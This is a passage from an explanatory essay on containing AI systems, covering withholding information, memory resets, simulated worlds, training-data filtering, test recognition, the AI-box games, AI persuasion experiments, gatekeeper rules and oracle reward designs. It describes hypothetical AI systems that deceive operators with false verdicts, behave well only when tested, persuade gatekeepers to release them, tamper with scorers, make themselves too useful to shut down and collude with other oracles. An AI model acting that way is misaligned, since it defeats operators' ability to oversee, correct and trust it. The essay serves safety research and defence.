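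Babcock and colleagues identify a similar conflict with value learning, the attempt to make a system learn what people want and help them get it. Value learning requires information about people's preferences, which is also useful for manipulating them. For example, a system that learns how much people hate letting a colleague down has also learned that an appeal on a colleague's behalf might work. Babcock and colleagues hope researchers can find a subset of this information that is enough to develop value learning but too little for manipulation. They don't expect this to solve the problem, and conclude that value learning will make it harder to protect operators by hiding information.

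### A removable store of facts

Operators could decide what a system may know for each task by keeping its factual knowledge in a separate store that it can read but not change. The bridge firm might connect a drive with data on the properties of steel while the server checks a design, then disconnect it afterwards. A question about foundations would need a different drive.

Because the system can't write to the store, it can't leave messages there for itself or change the recorded strength of a steel. The engineers can also remove one drive and repeat a question to see whether the answer depended on that drive. If the answer about a steel beam changes when they remove a file about the firm's staff, they should find out why.

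The method assumes that a system's facts are separate from its ability to reason. That is realistic for a conventional engineering program with a database, but a language model learns facts and skills together and stores both in the same weights. Operators can disconnect the model from an outside library, but it keeps what it learned during training.

### Wiping the memory after each answer

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested wiping an oracle's memory after every answer. Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep no memory between calls protected a customer's data. Ord's suggestion also protects the operators, because a system that starts afresh each time can't gradually learn which engineer is careless or which kinds of explanation she finds convincing. Babcock and colleagues use the term "medium containment" for a narrower version, which prevents a system from accumulating information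 about its researchers between runs.

Resets also weaken the strategy of answering 999 questions correctly and waiting for the one that matters, because the system can't count how many it has answered. And they let operators repeat a question without the system knowing. Suppose it gives a false verdict at random one time in ten. If the firm asks about the same design ten times, resetting the system each time, the chance of at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 0.1¹⁰, or about 65%.

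Repeating the question reveals nothing, however, if the system always gives the same false verdict on a particular design. Some strategies also work without memory. A system inclined to answer "sound" whenever it sees a certain joint will do so after every reset, because each copy starts from the same state and receives the same drawing.

Operators can also restore memory that a reset removed. If the engineer includes the last twenty verdicts with her next question, she returns up to 20 bits to the system. She may have to do this on a long project, because an agent that forgets everything each evening can't continue yesterday's work. Written notes at least let her see and edit what the system remembers, although the system might word them so that its next copy learns more from them than she does.

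### Simulated worlds

Chalmers, and later Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, considered running an AI system inside a simulated world. Chalmers argued that observers let information out, and he also addressed the information going in. To have any hope of a leakproof simulation, he wrote, people would have to avoid communicating with the systems inside and withhold information about humanity. They should also remove oddities that might suggest somebody had designed the world. He expected a vastly superhuman system to find such clues anyway, or to make plans based on the mere possibility that it had designers.

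He described two ways to build the simulation. The system's "brain" could be part of the simulated world and obey its physics, but this would need enormous computing power if the physics were as detailed as ours. Or the brain could run as a separate program connected to a simulated body. This needs much less computing power, and the system would find it harder to modify itself because it would never come across its own brain while exploring its world.

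Babcock and colleagues count a virtual environment with few clues about the outside as medium containment, and suggest that the program DeepMind trained to play Atari games was arguably already in one. Heavy containment would put all of the system's computation inside the virtual world and require a mathematical guarantee that even a complete description of that world reveals nothing significant about ours. They doubt that anyone could provide such a guarantee.

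Simulated worlds are better suited to testing a system than to using it. The system's assessment of a real bridge is useful only if the simulated steel behaves like real steel, so the firm would have to put some true facts into the simulation. The firm could still present the bridge as a puzzle without revealing that anyone intends to build it. That would make the system less likely to deceive the builders deliberately, but its answer could still be wrong.

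Keeping a system ignorant of the outside doesn't prevent escape either. The imagined Mario-playing system in *The AGI Containment Problem* could break out of its game without knowing that people exist. Chalmers also raised the moral problem that switching off the simulated systems could amount to genocide if they were conscious, though people could slow the simulation down while they decided what to do.

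### How much can a system work out for itself?

All these methods fail if the system can infer what its operators have withheld. Babcock and colleagues weren't sure people can judge what a body of data would reveal to a superhuman mind. They cited a disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious.

Yudkowsky made his case in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*, set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. Stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and after about seven weeks they have sent 4,194,304 bits, or roughly half a megabyte. The bits form a grid, and another grid arrives every ten years. From these few grids, physicists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe, and people come to believe that their own world is a simulation.

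The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. People study their psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, and use it to build tiny machines in the senders' world. This takes half a billion years on Earth but only three days for the senders, who never suspect anything. The people in the story stand for a contained AI system, and the senders for its operators.

Outside the story, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. But he argues that human scientists come nowhere near this limit, so the limit offers little reassurance about a much better reasoner.

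His standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. If the shortest program for a hypothesis H₁ is L₁ bits long and the shortest for H₂ is L₂, then after seeing data D the odds of H₁ against H₂ are

odds = 2^(L₂ − L₁) × P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)

A theory that needs 100 more bits than its rival starts with odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. It can catch up only if it predicts the data much better.

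A computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that the apple video could not provide that evidence. The video shows objects accelerating downwards. Newton's theory, in which masses attract one another, can explain this only if there is an enormous unseen mass below the picture. A simpler rule, that everything accelerates downwards at the same rate, predicts the same frames. Both therefore give the frames the same probability in the formula, so the simpler rule remains more probable however long the video lasts. If the frames can't establish Newton's theory, they are even less able to support Einstein's.

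Telling the theories apart requires isolating the attraction between objects. The push of a gentle breeze on an apple is billions of times stronger than the gravitational pull of another apple half a metre away. Henry Cavendish measured gravitational attraction in the eighteenth century using a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. As a final objection, titotal reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and grass were generated by software that contained neither theory of gravity.

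*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* makes the same point with a simpler example. If someone says they have three siblings, the first male and the second female, no amount of intelligence can reveal the sex of the third, because the statement doesn't contain that information.

George, in *Working towards human-level intelligence*, a set of undated slides, bases his argument on the data processing inequality. Suppose X is some fact about the world, Y is a set of observations and Z is anything computed from those observations alone. Then

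I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the information that one quantity gives about another. Going over the same data again can't add information about the world. George asks how long a superhuman AI would need to discover that the Earth takes 365 days to go round the sun if nobody yet knew how gravity worked. His answer is that the world produces data at its own pace, which limits how fast any system can learn.

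His example is weaker than it looks, because an astronomer could roughly estimate the length of a year from two nights of accurate timing. The stars return to the same position about 3 minutes and 56 seconds earlier each night, and dividing 24 hours by this difference gives about 366. The astronomer would have to assume that the drift stays steady, and would need longer to confirm it.

George was also arguing against runaway growth in AI abilities rather than discussing containment. Kevin Kelly makes a related argument on his blog The Technium, where he uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing. He argues that no system could work out how the human body functions just by reading the literature, because many of the necessary experiments haven't been done. That may limit how quickly an AI system could cure a disease, but influencing an operator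 may require only what people already know.

On the three frames of an apple, titotal has the better argument. Yudkowsky's broader warning is still partly right, because real inputs contain much more information than three frames, often including clues that the people who made them overlooked. A drawing in metric units that follows a British design code reveals something about where the bridge will stand, even without an address. A withheld fact is protected when it has no connection to the data. If nothing in the drawings depends on the chief engineer's name, no system can infer her name from them.

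### Filtering a language model's training data

Language models hardly need to infer such things, because developers train them on much of what people have written. Thousands of documents state the length of the year, for example, so a model doesn't have to work it out by timing the stars. The training text also includes psychology courses, sales manuals, accounts of successful frauds and papers on how to contain AI systems. Developers who want a model not to know about a subject have to remove text about it before training or try to suppress the knowledge afterwards.

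*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested removing text related to biological weapons before training. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. A fast keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and a small language model then selected which of those to remove. Filtering took little computation because only the flagged documents needed the slower check.

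The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 more steps on 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models with existing safeguards added after the original training, most of which fail within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

However, the filtered models could still use the missing information if it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had found it. If a developer filtered every document about the firm's inspectors out of the training data, an operator could undo the effect by pasting in one inspection report. Filtering therefore protects best when the operators also control what the system receives in use, as they can with the bridge server. It protects much less when the system is an agent that searches the web.

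Biological weapons are a much easier subject to remove from training data than human psychology. Suppose a training set has a trillion words and a filter finds 99% of the text on any subject. If a specialised subject like biological weapons makes up 0.01% of the data, the filter leaves a million words about it. If a fifth of the data reveals something about how people think, the filter leaves 2 billion words of it. Removing that fifth would also remove most fiction, history and ordinary conversation, which would make a language model much less useful.

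Narrower secrets are more promising. A company could exclude from the training data the designs of its own monitoring tools, its staff's names and the questions it uses in safety tests. This information takes up very little text, and a model can do most jobs without it. But other people may publish the same information, and a keyword search can miss a description that uses different words.

### Recognising a test

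Developers particularly want to keep a system from knowing whether it is being tested. *The AGI Containment Problem* predicted in 2016 that systems aware of a test would probably want to pass it, even if they lacked the property the test was meant to measure. A system that behaves well only during tests would give its developers false confidence.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured this awareness in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. Models have become much more capable since then, so the result is probably a poor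 guide to how well today's best would do.

Even imperfect recognition could distort test results. Suppose a system correctly recognises 75% of tests and mistakes 25% of real conversations for tests, which is roughly what a score of 0.83 allows. Suppose it also misbehaves in 4% of the conversations it thinks are real, and in none of the others. Developers would then see misbehaviour in 1% of their tests, although it would occur in 3% of real conversations.

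In the experiment, models could often identify a test when asked, but that doesn't show they would notice one unprompted or behave differently as a result. Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real use and removing giveaways such as invented company names. They could also filter published test questions out of the training data. But some tests have to depict rare and dramatic situations, such as an unguarded chance to disable a monitor, and that rarity makes them easier to recognize.

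### Starting from a restricted corpus

A stricter proposal than filtering out data that looks dangerous is to start with no data and add only what the system needs. The bridge firm might train a model on mathematics, mechanics, tables of material properties and millions of simulated structures. Anything the firm forgot to consider would then be missing by default, whereas a filter would let it through.

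Such a model would be much less versatile. It might be unable to follow a question in ordinary English or explain its verdict, and the firm would have to pay to train it instead of using a general model. There may also be too little engineering text to train a capable one, although simulated structures could make up some of the shortage. An economic adviser would need to know most of what the restriction was supposed to exclude.

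Even an engineering library contains knowledge about people. Reports on past collapses explain how the steel failed, but they also describe which warnings the inspectors ignored and which calculations nobody checked. If the firm leaves these reports out, the system will be less able to predict what the second group of engineers will miss, but it will lose some of the best evidence about why bridges collapse.

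## Can operators be protected from what the system tells them?

A system that has never read an accident report can still argue persuasively. If the bridge firm's system is allowed to write full sentences, it can argue that a design is sound, or that it would check designs better with a connection to the suppliers' websites. Social containment aims to stop people from acting on such arguments when they shouldn't. The early debate focused on the gatekeeper, the one person who could widen the system's access.

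### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in private text chats with two volunteer gatekeepers, and both let him out. He had offered to run the test because people often told him that no machine could talk them into releasing it, since they could always just say no. Each chat was to last at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if they still refused at the end. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March, and David McFadzean played for $20 in July.

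After the second game he wrote down rules for anyone who wanted to repeat it. The person playing the AI may use any argument, honest or not, but can't offer the other player money or anything else outside the game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until time is up, and may resist with logic, stubbornness or by dropping out of character. Only a voluntary release counts, so the AI player can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

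*Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which Yudkowsky played after gatekeepers began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, bringing his total to three releases in five games. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he was losing.

Justin Corwin ran 26 games with no time limit. Unlike Yudkowsky, whose players had come to him, Corwin approached his players. LessWrong reports that both men won many of their games but not all, though it gives no count of Corwin's wins.

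Other people have kept playing the AI box game, often with changes. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and changed the rules because he found Yudkowsky's lacking. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a two-hour game in which the gatekeeper let the AI out.

### What the games are worth as evidence

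A success rate of three out of five means very little. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, the result would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was far from random, because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to rely on a box and couldn't imagine a machine persuading them, though he thought his last three opponents were merely curious. People who volunteer to spend two hours arguing with someone playing an AI may also be unusually open to arguments.

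But Yudkowsky was disputing the claim that no argument could work, not trying to measure how often arguments succeed, and one honest counterexample is enough to refute that claim. Outsiders can't examine his counterexample, though, because the text of his games isn't public, as AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* notes. He kept it secret so that readers couldn't tell themselves they would have resisted that particular argument. His only hint was that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way". Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a machine could have used the same argument, or whether it worked only because both players were human. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

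*AI box role plays* includes a disagreement about whether a player is easier to persuade than a real gatekeeper. One contributor argues that a real gatekeeper would hold out longer because the world, not just a game, would be at stake. Another replies that a player can ignore every imagined consequence to win, while a real gatekeeper would have to take seriously an argument that release would do more good than harm. Yudkowsky's results offer faint evidence for the first view. He won both games in which refusing earned the gatekeeper $10 or $20, but only one of the three in which giving in cost the gatekeeper far more.

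The rules also take away most of the help a real gatekeeper would have. She has sole power over the decision and can't consult a friend or a committee. If she asks for a week to think, the AI player may announce that the week has passed. If she tests a cancer cure the system has offered, the AI player decides the result.

In another way the rules are too lenient on the operator. She can accept a blueprint for a dangerous machine, build every bridge the system recommends, or even give it a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape, and still win the game.

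### Persuasion by real AI systems

More recent experiments measured how well AI systems themselves persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work, including a 2025 study of GPT-4 by Salvi and others, which suggested that AI could approach or surpass the persuasiveness of ordinary people recruited online. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they compared AI with skilled people who had a strong incentive to win, using four experiments that covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants.

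In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. The table gives the shift in agreement compared with that group, and AI's lead over people in points.

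| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

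The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place. They did about one point better afterwards, which could easily be chance.

The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims it made also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of such claims was closely correlated with persuasiveness.

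Whether the claims were true mattered much less. Participants whose partners made more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied. An earlier study by Hackenburg, David Rand and others, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that additional training could raise an AI system's persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. Where these methods made a system more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

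The fourth experiment of 2026 measured behaviour as well as opinion. Each of 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to an AI gave about 21p more than the control group. People who had talked to one of 18 professional canvassers gave about 7p more than the control group, although the canvassers' company had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

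When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

These large, controlled experiments give good evidence that, in writing, AI can outdo expert humans at changing opinions and raising small donations. But unlike a trained gatekeeper, the participants had no instructions to refuse and almost nothing to lose by agreeing. If a gatekeeper's willingness to connect the server to the internet were 5 on a 100-point scale, a 13-point increase would raise it only to 18, and she would still refuse.

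Her initial opposition may not protect her very well, though. Among participants who started out against a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. An operator may also work with the same system for years, and the researchers leave open whether the effect would grow over repeated conversations.

The results don't support the idea of an argument that nobody can resist. AI beat the experts by a few points because it supplied many facts quickly, which operators can prevent. But developers have since released more capable models than those tested, and Yudkowsky's claim was about a machine far more capable than any of them.

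### Rules for gatekeepers

The most direct protection is to permit only short, specific questions and no open conversation. Moderately short answers protect the operator much less than one-word replies do. When researchers slowed the AI down and cut its messages by about four fifths, its persuasive effect fell by only about 30%, leaving it as persuasive as a coached champion.

The rule will also frustrate staff. An engineer who reads that her design is unsound wants to know why, but an explanation gives the system a chance to persuade her. The firm could instead have the system fill in a form with the number of the faulty joint and the load at which it fails. The engineer can check those figures herself, but a form can't capture every kind of fault.

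Several people could read each answer independently. Suppose a persuasive answer would sway any one reader 30% of the time. If three readers must all agree before anything changes, and each is swayed independently, the chance falls to 0.3³, or 2.7%. But the three are reading the same answer, so their judgments may not be independent. If one persuasive answer in ten sways everybody, the rest sway readers independently, and each reader's overall chance is still 30%, the chance that all three agree is about 11%.

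Adding readers increases the risk if each of them can act alone. If three people each have a 30% chance of plugging in the cable, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Yudkowsky suggested that others try a version of his game in which any committee member can release the AI, though only the full committee is authorized to.

The firm can close this gap by making it physically impossible for one person to widen access, for instance with a lock that needs two keys held by different people. Two-key rules tend to weaken with use, as the second person gets used to agreeing. The second person may also hear the case for access from the first, a colleague she trusts. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages can be unusually effective between people who know each other. An operator whom the system has already persuaded might therefore persuade her more effectively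 than the system could.

Prisons offer an informal comparison. Many prisoners argue for release, but few get out that way, because no single guard can free them. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a role-playing game's forum, Byzantine Laser suggested giving control of outside connections to people who have little or no contact with the AI. These people would be hard for the system to reach, but if they never saw its work, they would have to base their decisions on a summary from people who did.

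Screening can rule out staff with an obvious motive for breaking the rules, such as heavy debts, but it is harder to find people who can resist a good argument. Confidence is a poor guide, since Yudkowsky's first two opponents were both confident they would refuse and both gave in. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants into 49 overlapping groups by traits such as age, politics and psychology, and AI clearly outperformed the human persuaders in 45 of them. Its lead was a little smaller among people who already knew a lot about the issue, which is a modest argument for choosing gatekeepers who understand the subject.

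The firm can also write down beforehand what it will do after each possible answer, and rule that no request for wider access takes effect for six months, during which nobody discusses the request with the system. Persuasion faded so much in the experiments that a delay of this length would probably help. A shorter one might too, but the researchers didn't measure how quickly the effect wore off in the first few months.

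Such a rule is most likely to break in an emergency that nobody foresaw. LessWrong's list of ways a system might persuade people to release it includes predicting a disaster and later claiming that, if free, it could have prevented it. Suppose the server warns that a bridge already in use will fail tonight, and asks for live sensor readings to confirm this. If the rule has an exception for emergencies, the system needs only to argue that this is one, but without an exception, the firm may be ignoring a warning that could save lives.

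The firm can avoid much of this dilemma by deciding in advance to close the bridge and send inspectors whenever it receives such a warning. Neither step gives the system more access. The system could still raise false alarms, and after several expensive closures the firm might stop responding to real warnings.

### When staff take the system's side

All these rules depend on staff wanting to follow them. Captors sometimes come to sympathise with their captives, and another contributor to the forum discussion thought people guarding an AI could do the same. In 2022, Google dismissed an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had become convinced that its language model LaMDA was sentient and had published conversations with it. He wasn't guarding LaMDA against escape, and one case can't show how common such sympathy is. But he had spent months testing LaMDA, and it was much weaker than today's models.

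Good intentions don't necessarily protect a gatekeeper either. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that a highly capable system could offer to end poverty, war or disease, which would appeal to the sort of person a firm would want in the job. It might also exploit rivalries between staff. A gatekeeper who sincerely believes that thousands of patients will die if she refuses could give in without a bribe.

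The firm could move operators to other work every few months, before they become attached to the system. It would lose some of their experience, and over the years more people would be exposed to the system's arguments. The firm could also give staff a formal way to object to how it treats the system. Staff who are troubled by that treatment would then be less likely to secretly help the system escape, but the people who hear their objections could become targets for the system's persuasion.

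### Dependence without persuasion

A system can also gain influence over its operators by being useful. Armstrong suggests that an oracle could become so important to the economy or to society that people dare not turn it off, whatever it does. This is an argument without data, but the bridge example shows how it could happen even if the system never persuades anyone.

In the earlier figures, the second group of engineers caught nine out of ten unsound designs. The firm paid 0.5 per design with a truthful system, and switching it off would have cost only another 0.95. Now suppose that after years of the system being right, the engineers are out of practice and catch only half of the unsound designs. Without the system, building whatever passes their check would cost 5.25 per design on average, so the firm would do better to reject every design and pay 5. Switching the system off now costs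 4.5 per design, nearly five times as much as before, even though the system has not improved.

A false system has also become more dangerous. If the system began inverting its answers, the firm's expected cost would be 9.75 per design, up from 5.95 when the engineers were still in practice. The firm therefore has more to lose both by trusting the system and by giving it up.

An organization could keep its engineers in practice by having them assess some designs without seeing the system's answer, and by inserting known faults to measure how many they catch. This takes paid time, and the work seems unnecessary as long as the system is right, so a manager looking for savings would probably cut it early.

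### A system that talks to the public

A company with a popular chatbot faces a different problem because its users aren't gatekeepers. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. These people can't give the system access to anything on the company's servers, they have no instructions to refuse it, and the company wants them to find the system's answers useful. Social containment at this scale means limiting how a system's words change what a whole population believes and does.

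An argument that persuades 2% of people will usually fail against a single gatekeeper, but across a large population it will reliably persuade about 2%. Suppose 30 million people vote in an election, a fifth of them discuss it with the same system, and 2% of those switch from one candidate to the other as a result. Those 120,000 switched votes change the gap between the candidates by 240,000, or 0.8% of all votes.

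Effects in the real world might be smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people have limited attention and existing views that are hard to change for long, and that few would discuss a policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes without being paid. In mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can also matter more than how persuasive it is. But a widely used chatbot already reaches many people, and its users start the conversations themselves.

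The rules for gatekeepers are of little use for protecting the public. People won't accept one-word answers, and nobody can make them get two signatures before they change their minds. Labels don't seem to help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research which found that messages labelled as AI-generated were no less persuasive. Participants in their own study were so poor at spotting false claims that the researchers expect accuracy to depend on the people who build and deploy the systems.

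Some of the models in the experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so a carefully built system could leave the public better informed. But relying on developers gives them influence, because a company can decide which positions its model will argue for. Even if the system never does anything unauthorised, the company may sway the public through it.

Existing institutions limit some of the consequences. A patient whom a chatbot has talked into taking a drug may still need a prescription, and a homeowner who believes a wall can safely come down may still need a permit. These checks apply to the action, wherever the idea came from. But they cover only some actions. Voters, for example, don't have to explain their reasons to an official, and few people would want them to.

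Public attachment can also make a system hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users campaigned for the older model's return, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. The company could wait six months because it was retiring an old product. If it had to withdraw a dangerous model, it might face the same campaign and have only hours to act.

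## Can a system be given no reason to misuse the channel?

Two-key locks and six-month delays matter only if the system might try to get its operators to do something they shouldn't. Some researchers have tried to remove the motive instead. They consider a system that chooses its answers to earn reward, a number based on its performance, and design the reward so that influencing people doesn't increase it. If this worked, the bridge firm could let its system explain itself at length.

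### Forecasts that make themselves true

The obvious choice is to reward an oracle for accuracy. Statisticians reward accuracy with proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score when she reports the probability she believes. One such rule sets a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks rain has a 30% chance minimises her expected penalty by saying 30%.

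This works only if the forecast has no effect on the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

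f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts come out exactly right once people have read them: 10%, 60% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues call these fixed points and use them as their standard of honesty. Applying the squared penalty to this example gives:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
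| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets the lowest penalty by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes one 94.6% likely. This forecast is slightly inaccurate, but it makes the outcome nearly certain and so easier to predict. An AI that cared only about its score would start a bank run without any ill will towards the bank. Even an AI restricted to honest forecasts would have no reason to prefer a forecast of 10% to one of 90%, because both carry the same penalty.

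The problem extends beyond this example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at an extreme, such as 0% or 100%. For questions with two possible outcomes, a designer can choose a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as she likes. But these rules penalize errors near some probabilities vastly more than errors near others, so a system trained on them might forecast poorly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts.

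Another training method avoids rewarding influence. The trainer publishes a forecast, observes the resulting probability, adjusts the forecast to match as if that probability were fixed, and repeats. In the bank example, any first forecast below 60% ends up at 10%, and any above 60% ends up at 90%. The system ends up honest and never chooses between the two futures, but an unlucky first forecast can still ruin the bank.

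Other proposals add an outside check. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses audits that can reveal whether a forecaster misreported. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making forecasters compete for a fixed total reward. A forecaster rewarded only for beating a rival gains little from making the outcome easier for both to predict.

### The counterfactual oracle

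Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring only the answers that nobody reads. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the greatest possible reward.

Suppose an operator asks the oracle for a company's profit next year. After the oracle answers, a random device determines whether to hide the answer. Usually it doesn't, and the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before the operator reads the answer. Occasionally, perhaps one time in 100, the device hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system keeps a copy and scores it against the company's results once they are available.

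Call the erasure event E, and let I be 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. With a proper scoring rule S, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

and its expected value is

E[R] = P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

The oracle can't change P(E), which the random device sets. If S is the negative of the squared error, the rest becomes

E[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)²

When E happens, nobody reads o, so nobody can react to it. The average and variance of F in that case therefore don't depend on o, and the oracle can affect only the final bracket. It does best by setting o = E[F | E], the profit it would expect if nobody saw its answer. The oracle gains nothing by writing a message that would persuade the operator to release it, because it gets no reward if she reads the message, and the message can't persuade her if she doesn't.

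In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody hears a forecast. If a forecast o is published, the profit becomes 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast, or 4.2 + 0.6o. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, and the company then makes 7.8. A published forecast would come true only if o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives o = 10.5.

Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network on 26 invented companies that followed this rule. Its error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones, because every company made 30% more than its published forecast.

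The counterfactual oracle accurately predicts what would happen if nobody read its predictions, which makes it useful for warnings. If it predicts that a flood will drown 400 people and the town evacuates in response, the forecast turns out wrong but saves lives. It is less useful to an investor who wants to know what a company will actually earn.

The oracle also learns slowly. If one answer in 100 is erased, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. The automatic system also has to measure the outcome without help and resist manipulation, since the oracle would have an incentive to tamper with its scorer.

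The oracle design has more trouble with questions whose answers matter only if somebody reads them. The bridge firm rejects any bridge design that gets no verdict from the system, so after an erasure there would be no bridge to score the answer against. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment when the answer is erased. The firm would likewise have to build the bridge without seeing the verdict. Since a tenth of its designs are unsound, it would put up a dangerous bridge about once in every 1,000 designs. It could load-test a sample joint instead, but the oracle would then be predicting the test result, not what happens to the bridge. If the firm asks for advice, such as what to research next, there may be nothing to measure unless somebody follows the answer.

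### Choosing from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a fixed list that its designers believe to be harmless. A message that would lead to its release isn't on the list, so the oracle can't send it. For example, the list might name several companies, and the question might be whose shares will do best next week. If the list has N companies and the chosen one finishes in place r, the reward is

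R = (N − r) / (N − 1)

With five companies, picking the winner earns 1, picking the runner-up earns 0.75 and picking the worst earns 0.

The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its current answer. If it maximized its total reward over many questions, it could spread a dangerous message across several answers that each look harmless. Operators therefore finish and score one episode before starting the next.

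This oracle can handle some questions that the counterfactual oracle can't. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking it which research project to fund, then funding both the project it recommends and one picked at random. The oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice does than the random one. The bridge firm could test joints the same way.

But people read the answers, so forecasts can again be self-fulfilling. If investors bid up whichever company the oracle names until it finishes first, the oracle can name any of the five and earn the full reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions whose best answer stays the same after an answer is announced. Questions about the strength of steel joints meet this condition, since recommending a joint doesn't make it stronger.

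The bridge firm's list would have to include "sound", so the oracle could give that verdict falsely. It would gain nothing from doing so if the firm discovered the truth before the episode ended. But if a fault would bring the bridge down in its thirtieth year, the firm would have to keep the episode open for thirty years to remove the incentive.

### Several oracles at once

Both designs become much weaker when more than one oracle is running. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe operators who trust messages of up to five bits but need an answer from 1,024 possibilities, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If the operators can't check the first half on its own, the two halves could form a dangerous message that earns both oracles a high reward.

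Counterfactual oracles can fail in a similar way, a problem Armstrong later raised in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. When the device erases the first oracle's answer, people may still read the second's, which could lead them to build an AI that rewards the first oracle. The first oracle's answer could do the same for the second. The oracles could cooperate like this without communicating if each worked out that a similar system in the same position would probably make the same choice.

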